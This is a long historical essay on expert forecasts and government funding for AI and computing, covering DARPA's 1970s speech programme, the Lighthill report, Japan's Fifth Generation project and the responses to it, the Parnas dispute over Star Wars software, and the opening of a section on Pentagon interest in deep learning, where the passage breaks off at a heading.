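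Heilmeier was also stricter than the 1970 law, which required only a potential military relationship. Earlier IPTO directors had aimed to benefit the country as a whole, including the armed forces. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* calls his tenure the first prominent period in which DARPA interpreted military usefulness more narrowly. Roland and Shiman connect his strictness with the aftermath of Vietnam and Watergate, when Congress and the public had lost patience with the executive branch. But Heilmeier readily approved Robert Kahn's networking projects, which already had military uses.

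### The speech programme

One AI programme had measurable targets before Heilmeier arrived. In 1971 a study group led by Newell proposed that ARPA spend five years on machines that could understand spoken sentences. The machine was to handle continuous speech from many cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and a limited subject. It was to misunderstand fewer than one sentence in ten, though it could get individual words wrong if it got the meaning right. On a sufficiently fast computer, it was to take no more than a few times as long to process a sentence as the speaker took to say it.

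This feasibility judgement was unusually exact. The experts said what was achievable, under which conditions and by when, so anyone could later compare the result with the promise. Their conditions made the task considerably easier, because speakers would use a good microphone in a quiet room and the system could rely on an artificial grammar that excluded most of what people might ordinarily say.

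ARPA paid several teams to build systems that could understand speech. Carnegie Mellon produced two of the main ones, Hearsay-II and Harpy. In Hearsay-II, separate programs for sounds, words and grammar recorded their hypotheses in a shared store, known as a blackboard, where each could build on the others' results. Harpy used a simpler design, a single large network that combined every sentence the grammar allowed with its likely pronunciations. The program compared the incoming sound with paths through the network and kept only the most promising ones at each step. This limited the combinatorial explosion, but Harpy could not understand any sentence outside the network. The research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman built a third system, and the System Development Corporation worked on another with SRI, a research institute in California.

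In 1976 the speech recognition system Harpy handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words from five speakers with an error rate of about 5 per cent, and it generally gets credit for meeting the programme's targets. That is hard to reconcile with Roland and Shiman's statement that Heilmeier drastically cut speech research "when it failed to achieve its benchmarks". But the other teams' systems fell short, so someone judging the programme as a whole might have called it a failure.

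The bigger problem may have been that the 1971 targets did not reflect any military need. Harpy could answer requests about a collection of documents only if the speaker kept to its grammar, so an officer who phrased a request in his own way would have got nothing useful. By Heilmeier's standard, a laboratory system could pass every technical test and still not deserve a follow-on programme. This is a conjecture about his reasoning, but it fits his other decisions better than the idea that DARPA simply counted errors.

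If so, the experts lost the funding even though their forecast was sound. They had shown that a machine could do a carefully limited task by a given date, but DARPA's director wanted to know who would use such a machine.

### Did Lighthill cause the American cuts?

Much of the Pentagon's tightening began before the SRC published Lighthill's report in early 1973, so the report cannot have caused it. By then the Mansfield Amendment had been enacted and had lapsed, DARPA's budget was falling in real terms, IPTO was moving towards applied work, and the speech programme already had its five-year deadline.

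Heilmeier's cuts came after the Lighthill report, so it could have influenced them. American researchers knew about the report, since some had written to Flowers about it, and an official who already doubted AI would have found it useful. But when Heilmeier explained his dispute with the laboratories, he talked about proposals, progress reports and national security. He didn't cite the report, and his own demands were enough to produce the cuts.

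Haigh thinks it is unclear whether Lighthill's attack on one laboratory set off an international collapse in funding, or how it could have. Judging by the American evidence, it probably did not. At most, the report may have strengthened doubts that Congress and the Pentagon had reached independently.

### How cold were the 1970s?

The story about Lighthill is part of a larger one, in which funding and confidence in the field collapsed during a first "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980. Haigh accepts that a winter began in the late 1980s but rejects this account of an earlier one, which he suspects is based more on online summaries than on historical research.

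Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also searched Google's collection of scanned books and found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s. Its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, supposedly a golden age for AI.

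Nearly 1,000 people also registered for the international AI conference of 1977, and in 1979 American researchers founded their own association. Haigh suggests that the story of an AI winter survived despite this evidence because the people who gave keynote speeches and wrote memoirs had trained at the laboratories most dependent on DARPA. They mistook their own losses, in this account, for the experience of the whole field.

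These figures are good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but they are very little evidence of how much money it received. A student could join SIGART without a grant, and so could a programmer who only wanted to read its bulletin. SIGART's description of the field included people in other disciplines who thought AI research might be relevant to their work. The phrase count is even weaker evidence, because a book that attacked artificial intelligence used the phrase as often as one that praised it.

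Membership could grow even as funding per researcher fell. If total AI funding had stayed the same between 1973 and 1978, the amount per SIGART member would have fallen by almost two-thirds. Students who had trained on the generous grants of the 1960s would have been competing for their first positions in those years. Haigh describes his figures as a first step and allows that people at the most visible laboratories may have suffered. Testing the claim about funding would require yearly figures for AI grants from DARPA, the NSF and the armed services, adjusted for inflation. Without those figures, his evidence is compatible with the view of Kahn, who took over IPTO in 1979 convinced that basic research had been badly underfunded in the 1970s.

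## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the programmes that answered it, 1981–1992

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would talk with people in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and reason from stored knowledge. The name implied a leap past four earlier generations, which engineers distinguished mainly by their components, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The announcement gave American and British AI researchers, who had spent much of the 1970s defending their budgets, a new argument for more funding.

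### Who drew up the plan

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had spent two decades helping Japanese firms catch up with IBM, sponsored the Fifth Generation project. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project. About a hundred committee members held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. They discussed supercomputers, workstations and database machines, and made reasoning from stored knowledge the centre of the plan.

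Moto-oka's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, the proceedings of the Tokyo conference where Japan presented the plan, opens with papers by four of the planners. Moto-oka taught at Tokyo University and Aiso at Keio University, Karatsu worked for the electronics firm Matsushita, and Kazuhiro Fuchi came from MITI's own Electrotechnical Laboratory. In April 1982 the ministry opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) with Fuchi as director. The four had told the ministry that the project was feasible, and according to Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, they also chaired the committees that set ICOT's policy.

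Some of the project's goals were specific. The final prototype was to have about 1,000 processors and make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, while the first machine, due in 1983, would make 30,000. ICOT would spend three years on basic technology, four on subsystems and three on the prototype. Other goals were too vague to check. Moto-oka, quoted by Gaines, wrote that the new machines would become intelligent enough "to match that of a human being".

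### Logic programs and parallel machines

ICOT's technical bet was on logic programming. In most languages a programmer tells the computer what to do, one step after another. In a logic program the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Alain Colmerauer in Marseilles and Robert Kowalski in London had developed the approach, and its main language was Prolog. A very small Prolog program looks like this:

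```
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, cara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts: Ann is a parent of Ben, and Ben is a parent of Cara. The third is a rule, in which the capital letters stand for any person: X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user enters `grandparent(ann, Who)`, the computer applies the rule. It finds Ann's child, Ben, then Ben's child, and answers "cara", although nobody has told it that Ann is a grandparent. In the statement *Aim of the Project*, ICOT's planners proposed this kind of inference, over large stores of knowledge, as the core of future computing.

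The project's other main bet was on parallel hardware. Where several rules or facts might answer a question, different processors could in principle try them at the same time. This promised a large gain in speed, but it offered little help against the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had emphasised. If each step of a search offered ten choices, even a thousand processors could search only three steps deeper in the same time.

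Prolog also proved badly suited to parallel machines, because it could not express that several things happen at once. The researchers moved to languages in which each rule starts with a test, known as a guard. Once a rule passes its test, the program commits to it and drops the alternatives. Kazunori Ueda designed a simple language of this type, which Furukawa considered the project's most important invention. These languages made the processors easier to coordinate, but programmers lost the automatic search through alternatives that had been one of Prolog's attractions.

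### How Western experts reported it

The ministry invited observers from abroad, and many of the Westerners who took an interest had something to gain. David Warren, whose compiler had helped to establish Prolog, published a personal assessment in AI Magazine, *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982). Gaines, a computer scientist working in Canada, recalled how surprising it was that Japan had put AI at the centre of a national programme when the field had so little standing in the West. He also complained that the press kept confusing the project with a separate Japanese programme to build supercomputers for numerical calculation, which, unlike ICOT's, threatened an established American market.

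The most influential warning was a 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, by Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. A magazine version, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), argued that the wealth of nations would come to depend on knowledge more than on land, labour or capital. Machines that could reason with knowledge would therefore raise productivity in every industry, and whoever had the best ones would gain an "unequivocal advantage" in trade and in war. The article warned that Japan had a plan to build them and might have that advantage by the mid-1990s. It urged the United States, which had invented most of the technology but had no plan, to adopt one at once, though it left the form open.

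Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business, so their case was hard to refute with doubts about feasibility. But their own visit to ICOT in August 1982 offered plenty of reasons for doubt. They found forty researchers at long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, a few minicomputers and four terminals. Some of the staff came from companies that thought the project far too ambitious and had lent people only under pressure from MITI. The visitors set Fuchi's energy and charisma against these weaknesses.

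Fuchi was more cautious than his American admirers. Ahl (1984), in *Progress on the project*, asked him about the applications in the book, such as better yields for fishing fleets and better energy management. Fuchi thought it unrealistic to expect them from the ten-year project, and said that he had long been sceptical of AI. Japan's own announcement had promised help with fishing, farming and energy, so the Americans had not invented these examples.

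Feigenbaum led one of the main groups developing expert systems, the technology he expected to dominate computing, so a national plan would probably have paid for work like his. His extensive contacts in Japan made him better informed than most Americans, but he had no professional reason to play down what he saw there.

Feigenbaum's Stanford colleague John McCarthy was much less enthusiastic about the project. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, McCarthy (1983) described building parallel machines for logic programs as straightforward engineering, and he had little doubt that ICOT would succeed at it. But he thought the goals that concerned intelligence, such as common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He doubted that engineers on three-year loans from computer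 companies were the right people to try.

McCarthy also disputed the remedy. The Apollo programme had worked because its managers could see from the beginning how to reach the end, and they cut everything that was not part of the plan. He thought this approach would be disastrous in AI, where nobody knew which research would matter. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money. He too had an interest, because common sense was his speciality and his laboratory had done well when funders left researchers alone. But in his forecast he distinguished between what engineers could and could not promise, a distinction that Feigenbaum and McCorduck blurred in their argument.

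### What Japan spent

Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that the Japanese government would spend about $450 million over the decade and that industry would match or perhaps double this sum, which would bring the total to at least $900 million. In Britain, *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) put the proposed cost at about £700 million. A speaker in a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1984) mentioned reports that the Japanese government was investing some £200 million.

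According to Ahl, government funding started small, at ¥470 million (about $2 million) in the first year, and reached ¥5.1 billion (about $22 million) in 1984. The companies had lent staff but had not yet contributed any cash. By comparison, *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, published by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1985, estimates that American federal agencies spent $17.6 million on computer architecture research in 1982 alone.

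*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) gives the final cost as ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million. The dollar figure is close to the $450 million announced only because the yen had risen. At the 1984 exchange rate, the same sum was worth about $230 million, roughly half the government spending that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had reported and a quarter of the smallest total they had implied. Furukawa adds that MITI covered the whole budget. The companies contributed by lending staff, but the budget included none of the matching investment that had worried Americans.

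### What ICOT had built by 1992

ICOT had grown to about 200 researchers by its closing conference in June 1992, according to Michard, who reviewed the event. They had designed a workstation for logic programs and written its operating system in an extended form of Prolog. They had also built several parallel machines and tried them on chip design, theorem proving, genetic data and legal reasoning. Furukawa's figures imply that each processor made about 200,000 inferences a second. A thousand processors that never had to wait for one another would have made 200 million a second, which was within the target.

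Hardly anyone outside the project could use its results. Most of the software ran only on ICOT's own machines, so MITI paid for two more years of work to move it to ordinary computers. The computer industry had also moved away from the project's approach. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times report of June 1992 that described the project as "fizzling to a close" without having produced technology that Japanese companies wanted. The government was giving the software away. The newspaper did credit the project with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

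Participants in the Fifth Generation project judged it more kindly. Uchida and Fuchi wrote in *Preface* that they had solved most of the technical problems and completed the prototype. Fuchi told the New York Times that critics who had once called the project reckless now blamed it for missing its grand goals. ICOT asked foreign researchers for evaluations. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the use of logic as a single framework for hardware and software, and the large gains from parallel processing. Another evaluator wrote in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the project had raised Japan's scientific prestige, but that fixed phases and milestones suited industrial development better than ten years of basic research. The organisers had chosen evaluators who had worked with ICOT, so the criticism deserves more weight than the praise.

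McCarthy had predicted this outcome nine years earlier. ICOT built the parallel logic machines and did not produce computers with anything like human intelligence.

Some later writers think Western critics judged the project by an aim it never had. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal", and that the government was funding basic research to benefit the whole world. Furukawa similarly recalls that MITI wanted to move from catching up with foreign technology to contributing to science. ICOT invited foreign researchers, published its results and gave away its software, which partly supports these accounts.

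Japan did have commercial hopes for the project. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote Japanese planners who expected it to foster technology "for our own computer industry" and to give the country "bargaining power". The planners seem to have wanted both scientific prestige and industrial strength, and to have expected the prestige to lead to the strength. Western readers were right about these hopes but wrong to treat a small, risky research institute as the start of an industrial offensive.

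### Britain's Alvey programme

Keliher's history of the British response relies on interviews with sixty-one people, many of whom are unnamed and most of whom were partisan. Its chronology is more valuable than the interviewees' opinions because it shows what British researchers wanted before they heard the Japanese plan.

In August 1981 Donald Michie and Robert Kowalski met members of the Science and Engineering Research Council's computing committees to argue for a special programme in "intelligent knowledge based systems", another name for AI. In September the council's engineering board planned to cut funds for microelectronics research by 25 per cent over five years. Laurence Clarke of the electronics company GEC, who chaired one of the council's committees, and David Thomas of its Rutherford Appleton Laboratory decided to fight the cut by proposing a large national programme. Thomas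 had suggested something similar at a press seminar earlier that year.

Britain sent a team of six to the Tokyo conference in October, including Roger Needham, who had supported Lighthill in 1973 and would help to write the more generous review of British AI in 1982. The team returned convinced that the Japanese were serious. In November Clarke wrote to the Department of Industry to suggest a workshop on a national programme, and in January 1982 the whole Tokyo team met officials and researchers in Abingdon for four days. They proposed spending £250 million over five years, with AI as the single focus. By then, according to Keliher, the researchers' fight against the cut had become part of a British response to Japan.

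Ministers then appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. Alvey (1983) states in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* that the government set up the committee in response to the Japanese programme. When an MP asked about support for fifth generation computing, the minister John Butcher said that the term came from Japan, that the technology would probably matter a great deal to British industry, and that he had "therefore appointed a committee" (Hansard, 1982).

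The committee raised the price to about £350 million and changed what the money was for. Keliher's figures, in millions of pounds, allow a comparison:

| Area | Abingdon workshop | Alvey report |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | 65 | 90 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 |
| Demonstration projects | 30 | 58 |
| Interfaces between people and machines | 5 | 44 |
| AI research | 30 | 26 |
| Computer-aided chip design | 45 | 25 |
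| Other | 45 | 39 |
| **Total** | **250** | **352** |

AI research, the part closest to the Japanese project, received about 7 per cent. Even if all the demonstration projects had involved AI, its share would have been less than a quarter. Most of the committee's members came from industry, and its only university academic was added after the first meeting. An industrialist who prepared the section on chips told Keliher that he had reused a draft written for a European programme. Some officials suspected that the big companies would have done the chip research anyway, with their own money or the Ministry of Defence's.

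The government eventually agreed to pay £200 million, as much as the Commons speaker thought Japan's government was investing, even though Margaret Thatcher's ministers had come to power promising to intervene less in industry. The forecast about Japan was one of several reasons. Kenneth Baker, the minister for information technology, already favoured industrial support, and British computer firms were losing ground to American and Japanese competitors. But only a few months earlier the council had been planning a cut, and Clarke's committee had failed to reverse it by ordinary means. The Japanese announcement probably turned a dispute over research grants into a national programme.

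### ESPRIT and the American consortium

Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, conceived the European Community's programme, ESPRIT, in 1979 and brought together twelve large electronics companies to plan it. Keliher concludes that because ESPRIT predates the Japanese programme it was "in no way a response to it". That is right about ESPRIT's origins, since Japan's planners only began their discussions in 1979 and published the result in 1981. But the Community approved the full programme only after the Tokyo announcement, which could have helped it win approval.

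ESPRIT's founding papers cite Japan as one of two industrial rivals. Veronesi (1983), in *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on Energy, Research*, told the European Parliament that the Community was alarmingly inferior to the United States and Japan, and traced the proposal through a series of policy papers going back to 1974. The programme's content shows some signs of Japanese influence. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* lists five research areas and describes one as the move from data processing to "knowledge processing systems", the key to the next generation of computers. The other areas, such as microelectronics and office systems, were standard concerns of European industry. The plan called for up to 1,967 person-years of work annually, when ICOT had about forty researchers.

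American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, led by Admiral Bobby Inman. According to the New York Times report that Watkins reprints, MCC was a response to the Fifth Generation project. This is a journalist's summary from ten years later, so it is weaker evidence than a founding document, and American firms had other reasons to fear Japanese competition in chips and computers. McCarthy welcomed MCC as a way to pay for basic research without relying on a single government plan.

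ESPRIT would have existed without the Fifth Generation, and MCC might have. There is good evidence only for Britain that the forecast turned an existing wish into a much larger programme, and even there those seeking funding had their proposals ready before anyone went to Tokyo. Gaines wrote in 1984 that Japan's record in cars and semiconductors had made its plans credible, and that this credibility was now "legitimating much related research in the West". Researchers and companies could use that credibility to win support for AI, chips or software, whether or not ICOT was working on the same thing.

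## Computer scientists against missile-defence software, 1983–1993

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked for a defence against nuclear missiles, calling on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". An attack would unfold so fast that commanders would have to rely almost entirely on computers. His request led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist on one of its advisory panels, resigned and said publicly that nobody could build software for it that the country could trust. Later that year Congress roughly doubled the programme's budget.

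### Thirty minutes to respond

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office in charge, had appointed the Eastport Study Group to study the computing problem. The group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes the timing. A missile is fragile and easy to see while its engines burn, which lasts several minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, possibly with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to hit them, as they re-enter the atmosphere, may last only 40 seconds.

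The software for "battle management" would have to combine readings from many sensors, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check what they had hit. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Reginald Adams, describes a full attack as involving thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. A government study team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, had estimated that the software would need 10 million lines of code. The team warned that it would be far harder than any software project yet completed, but still recommended a research programme.

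### Why Parnas resigned

Parnas taught at the University of Victoria in Canada and had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He did not oppose weapons research and was still a consultant to the US Navy. He recalled in *SDI* (Parnas, 1988) that the SDIO had offered panel members $1,000 a day. According to The New York Times (1985), he reached his conclusion after attending the panel's first meeting. He explained it in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

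His argument began with the difference between software and other engineering. In most physical systems, a small change in conditions causes a small change in behaviour, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the system to behave similarly in between. In a program, changing one value can lead to a completely different sequence of steps. A program whose behaviour depends on just 60 yes-or-no conditions has more than a billion billion combinations to test. At a million a second, testing them all would take over 36,000 years.

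Programmers cope by trial and error. They release software when they are no longer finding many new mistakes, and they fix the rest as users report them. Parnas argued that missile defence ruled out this method for several reasons:

- **Unknown targets.** Programmers must make assumptions about what enemy missiles and decoys look like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the battle.
- **Unknown resources.** An attack would destroy some of the computers, sensors and communication links, and nobody could predict which. Programs can keep working through failures when those failures are rare, independent and familiar from experience, but these would be none of those things.
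- **No realistic test.** Only a nuclear war would reproduce the conditions. Even small changes to aircraft software required ground tests and then flight tests, and errors still turned up in combat.
- **No time for repairs.** The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam wrote corrections on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile attack would be over before anyone could do this.

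The program would also have to meet strict deadlines, though nobody would know its maximum workload in advance, and connect many weapons and sensors that their makers kept changing. Parnas claimed that Americans would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", not that such software was certain to fail. A country that doubted its defence would have to keep its nuclear missiles, so the weapons would not be obsolete.

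Parnas did not expect better methods to solve the problem. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rewrite an existing aircraft program using the best academic techniques. He expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished eight years later. He had learned that good methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they depended on experience with similar systems, which nobody had for SDI.

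### Why AI offered no way out

Almost none of this depended on AI. Parnas discussed AI because some people hoped that it would supply what ordinary programming could not. He distinguished two meanings of the term, the first of which, "AI-1", was any use of computers to solve problems that had previously required human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, such as statistical speech recognition, but each success relied on careful study of one problem, and there was no general technique to apply to other problems.

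David Parnas considered the rule-based programming used in expert systems, which he called "AI-2", dangerous. Its practitioners added a new rule whenever the program failed, and the resulting program's behaviour was too poorly understood to predict. Enthusiasts always gave him the same example of success, a program that configured VAX computers, but he had read that it had become a nightmare to maintain. His more basic objection was that no human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, so there were no experts whose rules a program could use.

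Automatic programming, in which a computer writes a program from a description of what it should do, had a similar weakness, because nobody knew enough about the battle to write a description that could be trusted. Mathematical proof didn't solve this problem, since it can show that a program matches its description but not that the description is right. Parnas also doubted that automatic programming would advance much beyond the programming languages of the day. That doubt is now outdated, since AI writes working software from instructions in plain English, but the lack of a trustworthy description would still be a problem.

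### A decentralised defence

The rest of the panel, chaired by Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California, met for 17 days that summer and reported in December. It concluded that the computing would be feasible with technology that could be developed in "the next several years", provided that the SDIO chose the right overall design.

The panel severely criticised the designs it had seen, in which contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory worth less than 5 per cent of the cost. It thought these designs would probably fail because they demanded software too complicated to test adequately. It also expected no breakthrough that would produce 10 million lines of error-free code, and did not think AI or automatic programming would be enough. Its members agreed with much of what Parnas had written about the state of software.

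The panel proposed making the satellites depend less on one another. Small "battle groups" of satellites would share detailed information among themselves and send only summaries upwards, so no central computer would have to track every object. In the first minutes of an attack, each weapon platform could choose its own targets. Sometimes two would fire at the same missile, but the panel's preliminary simulations suggested that this would require only about 20 per cent more shots than perfect coordination. The panel thought simpler software was worth the extra weapons.

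Decentralisation was also meant to solve the testing problem. The United States had never tested its nuclear missiles all at once, but it trusted them because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test one group and infer how the whole defence would perform.

This inference depends on the assumption that the groups fail independently. If each of ten groups has a one-in-ten chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten will fail is one in 10 billion. If they would all fail from the same cause, such as a shared programming error or a decoy that fools them all, the chance is one in ten. The panel proposed hiring different companies to write different versions of the software. It also recommended research into whether separate programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and acknowledged that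 such a tendency would count against this approach. Gordon (1985), in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, reported that Parnas told a Senate hearing in December 1985 that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs too. He was right at least about unknown targets, because different programs could rest on the same wrong guess about Soviet decoys.

The panel had also lowered the standard by not expecting systems deployed in the 1990s to be nearly perfect. It wanted the Soviet Union to be unsure that an attack would succeed, and an imperfect defence could do that. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, so the two sides were partly answering different questions.

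Both sides had reason to suspect the other's motives. Parnas wrote that every panel member stood to profit if the programme continued, and that none had built battle-management software. The SDIO had also asked the panel "to devise an appropriate computational/communication response", which assumed that such a response was possible. But the panel rejected the work of the SDIO's contractors, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted to please the SDIO.

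### Telephones, simulations and Brooks

At the Senate hearing, Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories compared missile defence to the American telephone network, which worked reliably even though individual parts often failed. Parnas answered that people used the network constantly and that no enemy was trying to make it fail.

John McCarthy's files contain drafts of another reply, written that summer. *Computing for SDI* (1985) accuses the critics of speaking beyond their competence to support a political cause. It recommends testing the software in simulated battles harsher than a real one, and using computers to check mathematical proofs of the software's most important parts. A second draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), adds that no principle of computer science limits how many correct lines of code people can write. That was true, but Parnas had not relied on one. The drafts argue that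 the system should not be called impossible while its requirements are unknown, but Parnas considered those unknown requirements the main reason not to trust it. Simulated battles would not resolve his objection, because they can only include enemy tactics that their designers have thought of.

Frederick Brooks of the University of North Carolina, who had managed the development of a famously difficult operating system at IBM, was perhaps the most authoritative person to argue that the software was feasible. Adams quotes him telling the Senate that he saw "no reason why we could not build" it with existing methods. But he did not believe AI would make the work easier. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) quoted Parnas's two definitions of AI and agreed "completely" with his criticism. Brooks thought the hard part of software was deciding exactly what it should do, and that no single invention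 would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade. He advised developers to start small and add functions as people used the program, which was difficult to do for a defence that nobody could use before a war.

Brooks also asked how good the software had to be. Parnas replied in a letter to a computing magazine that people must at least know the system would not fail catastrophically. Adams points out that a defence that stopped 99.9 per cent of 10,000 warheads would still let ten through.

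The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, later came close to Parnas's view. In *SDI* (1988), as quoted by Adams, it found no foreseeable way to ensure that the software "would not fail catastrophically when first used". It also examined the comparison with the telephone network, which had several advantages that missile defence lacked: years of heavy use in predictable conditions, stable requirements, failures that did little harm, and engineers who understood the systems that had preceded it. Designers and maintainers at Bell Laboratories had told Congress that even new telephone equipment rarely worked reliably at first.

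### What Congress paid

The budget shows no sign of a programme that an expert verdict had stopped. These are approximate amounts for each fiscal year, which starts the previous October, without adjustment for inflation:

| | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$ billion** | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

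Only the 1985 missile-defence budget came before Parnas's resignation. Funding more than doubled over the next four years, and Congress did not cut it sharply after its advisers reported pessimistic findings in May 1988.

In July 1985 the SDIO hoped for $33 billion over six years, according to The New York Times, but Congress provided less than $22 billion in any six years of this period. The software dispute might have contributed to the difference, but Congress was cutting requests before the dispute began. For 1985 the administration had asked for $1.78 billion, about a quarter more than it got. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress on SDI 1986* (1986) opens with a letter defending the $4.8 billion request for 1987 against suggestions that it was too ambitious. Congress granted about two-thirds of that amount.

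Members of Congress were also cautious because of the federal deficit, the cost of a full defence, unproven weapons and sensors, and the risk that tests would violate the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *Future SDI decision making*, a study of the Strategic Defense Initiative written almost five years after Reagan's speech, describes continuing disagreement about the programme's goals even as its funding grew. With so many objections, nobody can say how much the computer scientists raised or lowered spending.

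The critics had a better chance of influencing the design. In February 1986 the SDIO circulated the panel's report with a memorandum agreeing that battle management might be the hardest part of the programme. The SDIO opened a national centre for simulation and testing in 1988. By 1990, according to Adams, most agencies that had studied the problem preferred a decentralised design. Parnas deserves only part of the credit, because Fletcher's team had already warned against adding the software last, and the SDIO had appointed the computing panel before he resigned from it.

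Parnas's verdict did not stop the programme, partly because SDI was officially research into whether a defence was possible. The White House said that the results would allow a future president and Congress to decide in the early 1990s whether to build one. Supporters could therefore accept all his doubts and treat them as reasons for more research. Some colleagues told him privately that they knew the software could not be built, but that the money might pay for some good science. He thought this was wasteful and asked whether it was honest.

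A verdict about software was also easier to dispute than one about physics. *Speaking as scientists*, a paper on the Star Wars debate, contrasts physicists, who could appeal to fundamental laws, with computer professionals, who argued from complexity and the way people produce software. The Eastport panel acknowledged that no formula could predict whether a large software project would succeed. Legislators who heard Parnas and Brooks disagree had no calculation that could settle the dispute.

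In January 1991, as the Cold War was ending, President George H. W. Bush told the SDIO to prepare for limited attacks from any source instead of a massive Soviet one. This made the software problem smaller, since there would be far fewer warheads to track. Despite the Soviet Union's collapse, Congress increased the programme's budget for 1992, after Iraqi missile attacks during the Gulf War had given supporters a new argument. In May 1993 Les Aspin, President Bill Clinton's defence secretary, announced the end of the Star Wars era, renamed the SDIO and gave priority to defence against shorter-range missiles. Nobody had built the software for the defence that Reagan had described, so the disagreement between Parnas and the Eastport panel was never tested in practice.

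## American defence AI after deep learning, 2014–2021

In November 2014 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, what was keeping the armed forces from using autonomous systems more. Pentagon leaders were starting to promote a "Third Offset Strategy", which relied on AI and robotics to give the United States an advantage over its strongest rivals, as nuclear weapons and precision-guided munitions had in earlier decades. In the 1980s, experts had argued about whether anyone could build trustworthy software for missile defence. Thirty years later, companies were selling software that recognised faces and speech, and the Pentagon's advisers argued about how much of it would work in war. Some also had to judge whether the technology was leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least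 as well as people.

### What deep learning could do by 2016

The new software used deep learning, a way of training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, explained the method to the Pentagon in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, then adds the results and a constant. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise, it passes on zero. With inputs of 2 and 3, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 1, the total is −1, so the unit passes on zero. During training, a computer compares the network's answers with the correct ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of examples.

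Researchers had the basic method of deep learning by the 1980s, but they lacked fast enough chips and large collections of labelled examples. In 2012 a seven-layer network with about 61 million weights won the main image recognition contest, and the 2015 winner had 152 layers. According to JASON, computers' error rate in captioning images fell from 25 per cent in 2011 to about 3 per cent in 2015, compared with an accepted figure of about 5 per cent for people. Google's error rate in recognising single spoken words fell from 23 to 8 per cent in two years.

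Defence planners could see an immediate use for deep learning. Engineers had once built and measured careful models of each target, such as a tank, and coded the data by hand so that a computer could recognise it. Now they could train a network on pictures of targets and other objects, and retrain it when the enemy fielded something new. Rivals could do the same, because most of the progress was coming from companies that sold their products around the world.

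### Who asked and who answered

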